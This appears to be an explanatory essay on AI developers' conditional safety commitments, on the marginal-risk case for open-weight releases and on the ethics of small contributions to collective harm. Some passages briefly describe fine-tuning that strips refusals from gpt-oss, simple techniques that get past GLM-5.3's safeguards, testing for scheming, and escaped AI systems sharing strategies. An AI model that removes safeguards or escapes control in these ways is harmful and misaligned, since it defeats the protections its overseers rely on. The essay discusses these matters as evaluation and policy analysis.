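Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason to make safety commitments depend on competitors. People face the combined risk from all developers, and one company can remove only its own part. If a careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company also loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and with it much of its influence on everyone else. A promise to keep its own risk acceptable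 could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

This argument differs from the one in the 2024 clause, where Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk. Anthropic now argues that the total risk could be larger without it, which may be true even if its own systems are quite dangerous. In the earlier example of companies racing to build superintelligence, a third developer with a 30% chance of making its system safe lowered the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to 82.7% by joining two developers with a 10% chance each.

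Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives further reasons not to promise a unilateral pause. A pause might be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused then would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

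Karnofsky also says that Anthropic's old promise put everyone who assessed a model under pressure to find that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because finding that it had would force the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he says that he felt this pressure. He saw no realistic way to reach the required security within the two years or so that the company's leaders thought they might have, without a pause that could last for years.

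One objection is that the companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would prefer that everyone held back but none wants to do so alone. If so, Anthropic would make cooperation harder by abandoning its promise first. Karnofsky answers that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he doubts that anyone could write down in advance when it would be a good idea.

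### Objections to the argument

Some critics object mainly to the broken promise. One reader replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, although the text always allowed revisions. The broken promise gives competitors and governments less reason to rely on Anthropic's future promises, but it doesn't refute the collective-action argument.

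Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also agree that the old escape clause would have tempted the company to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. But they worry that the public would react far less to a published admission of unacceptable risk than to a pause, and that other companies could copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that came with them. In March 2026, they argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning for it harder. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with mandatory testing and limits on the speed of development.

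A deeper objection is that the argument takes the speed of the other companies as given. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company gets others to copy its practices. For example, new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, which makes those companies more interested in them. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade, especially since a company can set an example from second place.

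In the racing example, the careful third developer lowers the total risk only if its arrival doesn't make the other two much more careless. Each of those two has a 10% chance of making a system safe, and if the added competition cut that to below about 4.4%, the total risk would be higher than if the third had stayed out. Nobody has measured how Anthropic's presence affects its competitors' care, and both sides rely on their impressions of it.

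### What Anthropic promises if competitors are careful

Version 3.4 has an appendix with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and delay as needed while the lead is significant |
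| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence of the improvement, and that Anthropic could achieve it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

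These leave out the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, although total risk may well be at its highest. The company remains free to pause, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update, and the policy now adds that the company would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's policy also places the burden of proof differently from OpenAI's clause. OpenAI needs evidence that a rival is careless before it may weaken its safeguards, so if it can't find out, the safeguards stay. Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful. If it can't find out, it has no duty to delay. Companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models, so these defaults will often apply.

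Karnofsky defends this default by arguing that a promise to pause even without proof that rivals are being careful could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea. He describes the three commitments as a signal of intentions, not an ambitious attempt to solve the coordination problem. The commitments could still help if companies published good evidence of their safety measures. Without that evidence, every company could sincerely promise to be as careful as the others and wait for someone else to go first.

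### What a company has to verify

Before relaxing its safeguards because of a rival, a company has to establish three things, according to Williams and colleagues:

1. The rival's model has really crossed the capability threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards are really weaker.
3. Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A company has trouble telling whether even its own model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only public claims, which can be exaggerated or based on different tests.

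A rival's safeguards are hard to assess because companies keep some of them confidential, testers can't detect all of them from a model's behaviour, and two companies may get equivalent protection from quite different techniques. If a company overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its safeguards, relaxing its own safeguards looks harmless, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to make both errors.

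The third can fail even when the company is right about the rival. Suppose 100 people a year try to use AI for the same kind of attack. Forty use a careless company's model, which gives them a 10% chance of success. The other 60 use a better-known model from a careful company, whose safeguards keep their chance at 1%. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$40 \times 0.10 + 60 \times 0.01 = 4.6$$

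If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, all 100 people have a 10% chance, and the expected number of attacks more than doubles to 10, even though the careless model was available to everyone all along. If the careful company weakens its safeguards only to the point where its model gives an 8% chance, it stays more protective than its rival, as OpenAI's clause requires, but the expected number still rises to 8.8. The requirement not to meaningfully increase total risk is therefore much more important than the requirement to stay more protective than the rival.

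For relaxing to add nothing, the 60 would have to be able and willing to get the same help from the careless company. Williams and colleagues name three conditions for this:

- **Awareness.** Attackers have to know that the careless model exists and can help them. Many might just use the best-known model, and a company may not publicise its model's dangerous abilities.
- **Low switching costs.** Attackers have to be able to change models easily. Williams and colleagues think they usually can, except perhaps when they have to move from a closed model to an open-weight one.
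- **No complementarity.** Using both models must be no better than using one. If the two had different strengths and together gave a 15% chance of success, there could be 15 successful attacks instead of 10.

The researchers rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. They relied on their own judgement because there is little public data on how attackers choose between models. But a company that wants to use the clause has no better data, and the company is responsible for showing that the total won't rise.

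### Accidents and loss of control

The argument mostly fails for accidents, because a model's accidents harm its own users. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous health advice or worsens their delusions, they are no better off because another company's chatbot is just as bad. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and a careful one has 90 million. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match, the number of people exposed to the weaker protection rises tenfold. Similarly, one airline's crashes do not prevent another's. Williams and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where it is hard to imagine a company asking to lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

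Loss of control is similar, since each dangerous system is another chance for something to go wrong. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control together than any one of them alone.

This is a serious problem for a clause that relies on the added risk being small. It is less of a problem for version 3 of Anthropic's policy, because a company can admit that it adds a separate source of danger and still claim that its research and example reduce total risk by more than it adds. Whether someone may contribute to a harm that others would cause anyway is also a moral question, which these calculations don't settle.

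### Sudden collapse and slow erosion

If companies relax their safeguards whenever a rival does, standards could fall across the industry even if everyone verifies everything correctly. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden and a slow form of this decline. In the sudden form, a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible company sets the standard. In the slow form, the "boiling frog" problem described earlier, standards fall through many small relaxations.

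OpenAI's conditions are better suited to a sudden drop in safeguards than to slow erosion. A public announcement would alert regulators, who could try to force the first company to restore its safeguards before others copied it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival also rules out undercutting that rival, but the rival could still weaken its safeguards further. When safeguards erode slowly, announcements help only if someone tracks their combined effect, and no company is responsible for doing that.

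Some pressures encourage companies to keep their safeguards. A reputation for being careful can attract customers and staff. Relaxing a safeguard may also increase a company's legal liability, because the company acknowledged the risk when it adopted the safeguard and would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Unilateral restraint in late 2026

Anthropic's conditional promises became more relevant on 10 November 2026, when the company disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold by itself. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible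 range of 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

Eight days later, a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reported in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, also criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. This criticism shows that abandoning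 a promise of restraint can damage a company's reputation, even if the company explains its reasons openly. That may encourage companies to keep such promises, or to avoid making them, but the criticism is not evidence on whether a unilateral pause would reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He added that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced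 AI models to improve safety*.

None of the three competitor commitments seems to have required the delay. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hardly a clear lead, and he presented the delay as voluntary. A company can therefore show some restraint without being required to and without waiting for its rivals. But a six-week delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if making a model safe took two years.

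The delay probably has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns when the training run begins.

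Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, which could have a larger effect because the wait recurs with every model. Lifland expects that keeping this wait as progress accelerates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

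The six weeks had purposes other than delaying progress, and the estimate doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. The estimate also weakens one part of the collective-action argument. If a six-week delay in training sets Anthropic back only a few days, short delays for safety work don't put it far behind its rivals, and it could promise more of them unconditionally. The commercial cost may be larger, since customers might leave while they wait for a new model. Pausing all research would also slow progress much more than delaying one training run.

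Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole frontier.

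## Releasing open-weight models on the ground that similar ones exist

A company can restore a safeguard it has relaxed on a closed model, but it can't take back weights it has published, and other people can train the refusals out of their copies. Developers mostly judge open-weight releases by a marginal criterion, asking how much risk the new model adds to that from open models people have already downloaded.

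There are good reasons to judge an open-weight release by how much risk it adds to that from similar models already available. Released weights cannot be recalled, so the developer cannot remove the risk that earlier open models already pose. Close substitutes usually exist, because several companies release models of similar ability within a few months of each other. And since attackers can remove the safeguards from any of these models, a developer mainly has to compare their capabilities.

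But irreversibility also makes a wrong estimate more costly. Take the engineered epidemic again, with its limit of 10 in a million per year on each addition. A developer's tests suggest that a model adds 5, but there is a 10% chance that they missed something and the true figure is 200. If the model is closed and the company would notice the error and withdraw it after three months, the expected addition in the first year is

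$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 200 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 9.5$$

and the model passes. With open weights there is no withdrawal, so the expected addition is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 200 = 24.5$. The model fails, and the extra risk continues in later years.

### How the marginal test entered US policy

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that asked for a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. Most commenters who addressed whether to use a marginal analysis wanted one, including Meta, Microsoft and several civil society groups.

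NTIA counts a risk of open models as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights, and greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines and smaller AI models. It must also come from future open models and add to the risk from those already released.

The marginal risk is therefore the model's smallest uplift over any of the baselines. In the earlier table of made-up success rates, the new model had an uplift of 7 points over the internet, 2 over the best open model and 0 over the best competitor's model. If that competitor's model is closed but helps attackers freely, the marginal risk is zero. If it has safeguards that work, attackers get less help from it, and the open model's marginal risk is larger. Better safeguards on closed models therefore make releasing the same open model look worse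 by this test.

NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. That is close to an absolute criterion, but the agency left the thresholds for the government to develop later. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended monitoring the risks, measuring the lag between closed and open models, and being ready to act. It acknowledged that under this plan, evidence of danger may arrive only after someone has released the model.

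President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Government institutes in the US and UK now do much of the measuring that NTIA wanted, but acting on the results is difficult. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. For now, developers apply the marginal test to themselves.

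### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, was below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. It then considers whether someone could fine-tune the model until it reached the threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. These two questions correspond fairly well to the absolute and marginal criteria.

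OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. Then they trained one version to research biology with a web browser and another to solve puzzles from hacking competitions.

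The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below "High", and those of three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Usually about level with the best; clearly ahead on one |
| Outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
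| Hacking | Worse on the competition puzzles; neither model could attack a simulated network without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that the marginal risk was small.

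The comparison with open models probably overstates the added risk of releasing the model, because the researchers didn't give the other models the same malicious training and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The comparison with "High" could understate the model's risk, because real attackers might have better data and tools than the researchers used.

An absolute criterion on standalone risk would have led to the same verdict if "High" is a sensible limit, but outsiders can't check whether it is. METR (2025) reviewed the testing method before the release and noted that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. When METR asked what results would count as "High", OpenAI first said that it decides by a holistic process, and later that it has internal thresholds fixed in advance, which it did not share. METR worked under a nondisclosure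 agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

OpenAI's two questions don't cover the total risk from all open models, so there is no verdict on ecosystem risk to check. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could raise it to dangerous levels even if no single release clearly increased it.

### Thinking Machines' Inkling

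Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its Inkling model in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the main question was the marginal one of whether it would add material risk beyond existing open models.

The company's internal tests covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model to give dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

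Thinking Machines also ran a worst-case fine-tuning study. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions variants with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company found Inkling materially below the frontier on loss of control and concluded overall that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

The company says that finding a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make harmful capabilities easier to use. This improves on comparing test scores alone, because two models with equal scores aren't perfect substitutes if some people can use only one of them. Inkling is hard to run at home, since even the compressed version needs at least 600 GB of graphics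 memory, but other companies sell access to it.

The model card does not give enough information to judge whether Inkling's release would have met an absolute criterion. It reports scores on about twenty general benchmarks and three tests of refusals, but none for dangerous capabilities, and it states no limit on total risk. Inkling did better than the five other open models listed on the hardest refusal test, but this offers limited reassurance because users can remove the refusals.

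Thinking Machines asks whether "the ecosystem" is ready, meaning whether defenders can patch their systems and catch attacks. This question concerns total risk, but the company doesn't say at what level of risk it would answer no. It adds that a model held back today can become less risky later as the ecosystem changes. This could happen because defences have improved, which lowers total risk, or because someone else has released a similar model, which lowers only the risk that releasing this one would add.

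The two decisions also show how far the baseline moved in eleven months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that doesn't measure danger, gpt-oss scored 14.9% without tools. Inkling scored 29.7% on the text questions, about twice as high but still well below the 40.1% scored by GLM-5.2, the best open model in its comparison.

One open release can also help to produce the next. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in Inkling's final training phase, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Kimi K2.5 is itself one of the similar models that make Inkling look unremarkable.

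### Where the November 2026 framework stops

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with GLM's developer Z.AI, gives marginal analysis a smaller role. Developers use this analysis to set the level of scrutiny, as described earlier, and to check whether a model just repeats what is easily available elsewhere. But the framework treats that check as only part of the risk analysis, because people can fine-tune a model after release and make it more dangerous than it was when compared.

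To decide whether the risk is acceptable, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from these three factors exceeds what society can withstand. This criterion is absolute in form, but the framework recommends a holistic judgement and gives no figure for how much society can withstand.

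The result puts a model in one of three zones. A green model may have a full open release only if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified copies. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red model is not released. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, the developer can do little about it, and others have to limit the damage.

All this applies to one release at a time. The framework acknowledges that small increases can compound, and asks developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have "shifted the appropriate threshold for release". It doesn't say in which direction, so one developer could tighten its threshold because total risk has risen, while another loosens it because the capability has become common.

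The framework also leaves out loss of control because of a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This is also a marginal argument, and relying on it is risky because each uncontrolled system may be a separate source of harm that adds to the total risk.

The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access first, then broadened access, and released the full weights last. Staging gave defenders some time, but releasing the weights was still irreversible. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They also found that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.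 If they are right, GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone only if it was acceptably safe without safeguards.

### Open models and "Black October"

The release of GLM-5.3 also tested the warnings about open models. GLM-5.3 was roughly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners in April. More than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that releasing Mythos itself openly in April would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

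A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including flaws involving PHP and GitLab, and people soon called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" understates a costly and turbulent change in how the industry works with software. He still distinguishes technology companies having to work much harder from public infrastructure going down, and thinks only the first has happened so far. He also points out that finding a flaw is just one step in an attack. For instance, Epoch AI's Firefox exploit works only if the victim visits the attacker's website.

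October's disclosures are poor evidence for either side. A disclosure means that someone found and reported a flaw, which may be the first step towards fixing it. It doesn't show whether they used an open model to find it, and people find many flaws with closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

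That number also weakens Lambert's argument about April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for months. If Anthropic had published that model's weights in April, attackers and defenders would have started looking for the same flaws on the same day. The limited harm in September is therefore weak evidence of how much harm an April release would have done.

A quiet month is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if GLM-5.3 raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 5%, a terrible increase, the chance of no such attack in the first two months would still be about 99%. Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate collapse, but it can't show that the added risk was small.

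### Whether to keep releasing

Much of the case for continued release concerns hacking. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that there are far more defenders than attackers, that defenders have more computing power, and that they can check their own software before shipping it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI may help them less than it helps defenders. Saxe adds that AI has been able to help with scams for years without transforming what attackers do. Saxe also argues that it would be very risky for American companies to abandon the market for frontier open models.

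Openness also has its own benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers need a model's weights to study its internals. If an equally dangerous open model is already on thousands of computers, refusing to publish another gives up these benefits and prevents almost no attacks.

Critics can use part of Saxe's own argument. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where companies monitor and block them. He also says attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing the safety training and adding their own training. If so, a developer can't cite a dangerous closed model as a reason to release an open one.

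Defenders may also have the advantage only in software. A company can fix a browser flaw within days, but nobody can update people's immune systems that way. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

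Perhaps the best argument against release is that substitutes reduce its benefits as well as its risk. If existing open models can do nearly everything the new one can, the hospital and the researchers can use those and lose little by waiting. A developer who counts only the added risk but all of the benefits will favour release almost every time. NTIA defined marginal benefits alongside marginal risks, and a fair comparison has to use both.

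If a model is clearly behind existing open ones in every dangerous field, both amounts are small and its release is easy to defend on marginal grounds. Releasing the first open model to reach a dangerous new level fails even the marginal criterion. Models slightly ahead of the rest, like gpt-oss in biology, are harder to judge because the addition is within the noise of the tests and the next developer will use the new level as the baseline.

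## Responsibility for a small addition to a large risk

A developer who points out that a release adds little risk is often also making the moral claim that nobody does wrong by adding a tiny amount to a harm, or by doing what others would have done anyway. Glover (1975) examined this claim in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". The two parts of the claim need separate answers because they describe different situations. A household that drives less reduces the world's emissions very slightly, but a chemist who turns down a job at a weapons laboratory may change nothing if another chemist takes it, however important the job is.

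### One bean from every plate

Glover illustrates tiny contributions with a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of 100 baked beans. In the first raid, each of 100 bandits eats one plateful. A week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers have again lost their entire lunches.

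Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, describes Glover's answer as a principle of divisibility. When small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each counts as a fraction of that harm and not as zero. In each raid, every bandit eats 100 beans, or one villager's lunch. Assessors repeat the bandits' mistake if they count every addition below a significance threshold as zero and never add them up.

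Glover doesn't apply the principle to outcomes with a sharp boundary, such as elections, where further votes change nothing once a candidate has a majority. He thinks an action isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, but he warns that people often overlook indirect effects. For example, a party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, so it loses more votes.

### What people do together

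In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two gunmen who shoot the same man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we judge each shot only by the difference it made, neither man did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms nobody.

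He applies the same idea to imperceptible effects. In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns left the victim in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

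Parfit believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. On that view, each of these "harmless torturers" causes as much suffering as before and spreads it over a thousand people. But many readers deny that pain can worsen unnoticeably, so he prefers to rely on what the torturers do together.

The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. Parfit proposes the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This works for the gunmen, since both would have had to hold their fire, and it leaves out bystanders. It works less well when more people contribute than the harm requires, because there may be several smallest groups. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, also asks why a person whose act made no difference should count as a member. She reports that Parfit admitted in 1986 that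 his more detailed principles excluded the acts he wanted to condemn.

Dividing the total equally among the contributors doesn't work either. Parfit imagines five people who go to rescue a hundred trapped miners when four would be enough. Each person's equal share is twenty lives. Suppose the fifth could instead save ten other people alone. A fifth rescuer who counted equal shares would stay, because twenty is more than ten, and the ten others would die needlessly. The choice here should depend on the marginal effect, which is what changes if the fifth rescuer leaves.

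### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to keep that question and still condemn the acts that add up to great harm. He is defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. In his main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25, and each chicken suffers on a factory farm. A shopper who buys one chicken will probably change nothing. But there is a 1 in 25 chance that the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, in which case one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer. The expected harm, counted in chickens, is

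$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1$$

The shopper is therefore responsible, on average, for one chicken's suffering, as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale. The crate's size doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the harm larger in the same proportion.

Parfit warned against treating small chances as zero. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored any one-in-a-million daily chance that a component would fail and cause a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, they would run that risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

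Kagan's calculation assumes that the shopper has no special information. If she knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, her purchase brings the total to 67 and can't trigger an order. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to her purchase, leaving aside her influence on other people.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected value. One of his arguments, described in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that suppliers have buffers, and a shopper who knows about them may be confident of being far from a threshold. If a shopper's chance of triggering the order is 1 in 2,500, the expected harm is a hundredth of a chicken. This is a good reason not to assume that every shopper's expected harm equals the average. But the lower figure needs evidence about the buffers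 to justify it, and another shopper's purchases may have a higher chance than average of triggering the order.

Kagan also needs thresholds in the torture case, where there don't seem to be any. He imagines asking the victim at every setting, "Are you in pain?" The victim says no at setting 0 and yes at setting 1,000, so the answer must change somewhere in between. At least one turn of the switch therefore makes a noticeable difference, and each torturer risks making that turn.

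### Nefsky's objections

Nefsky replies that Kagan's argument is a version of the sorites, an ancient paradox about how grains of sand can form a heap when no single grain seems to make the difference. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) summarises her view that the boundary between more and less pain may be too vague for one tiny step to cross, and that an unsolved paradox can't prove that a sharp boundary exists. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr 2024) judges that Nefsky has found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but hasn't shown that its conclusion is false. That judgement seems fair, and it means that Kagan's method is safest where a real trigger exists, as it does with a butcher's orders or a reactor failure.

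In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a different problem. Ms. Lavish drives a gas-guzzling SUV several times a day and takes it out on Sundays for fun. Ms. Green hardly ever drives, but occasionally drives an hour to hike in the woods. Suppose one of Green's trips produces the same emissions as one of Lavish's Sunday drives, and each woman enjoys her trip equally. The two trips then have the same expected harms and benefits, so judged on those alone, either both are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds both verdicts implausible.

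This is a problem for a theory of personal duty but less of one for a regulator, because the two trips add the same risk. A regulator who wants to treat the two drivers differently can limit each person's annual emissions, which would restrict Lavish but not Green.

Nefsky thinks that participation alone doesn't explain why people share responsibility. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she describes two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them. Adding the quarter would bring the total to $15.25, which still buys only three, so the third person has no moral reason to add it just to take part. Nefsky argues that a contribution has to be capable of helping to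 bring about the outcome, but that it can help without being decisive.

### When someone else would do it

Venkatesh points out that expected value can't answer the chemist's argument. He uses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which George, a scientist who opposes chemical weapons, learns that another scientist will take a weapons job if he refuses it. The job certainly contributes to the harm. But if the other scientist would do equivalent work, George adds nothing to the harm by accepting, so there isn't even a small added probability to multiply by the size of the harm. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption.

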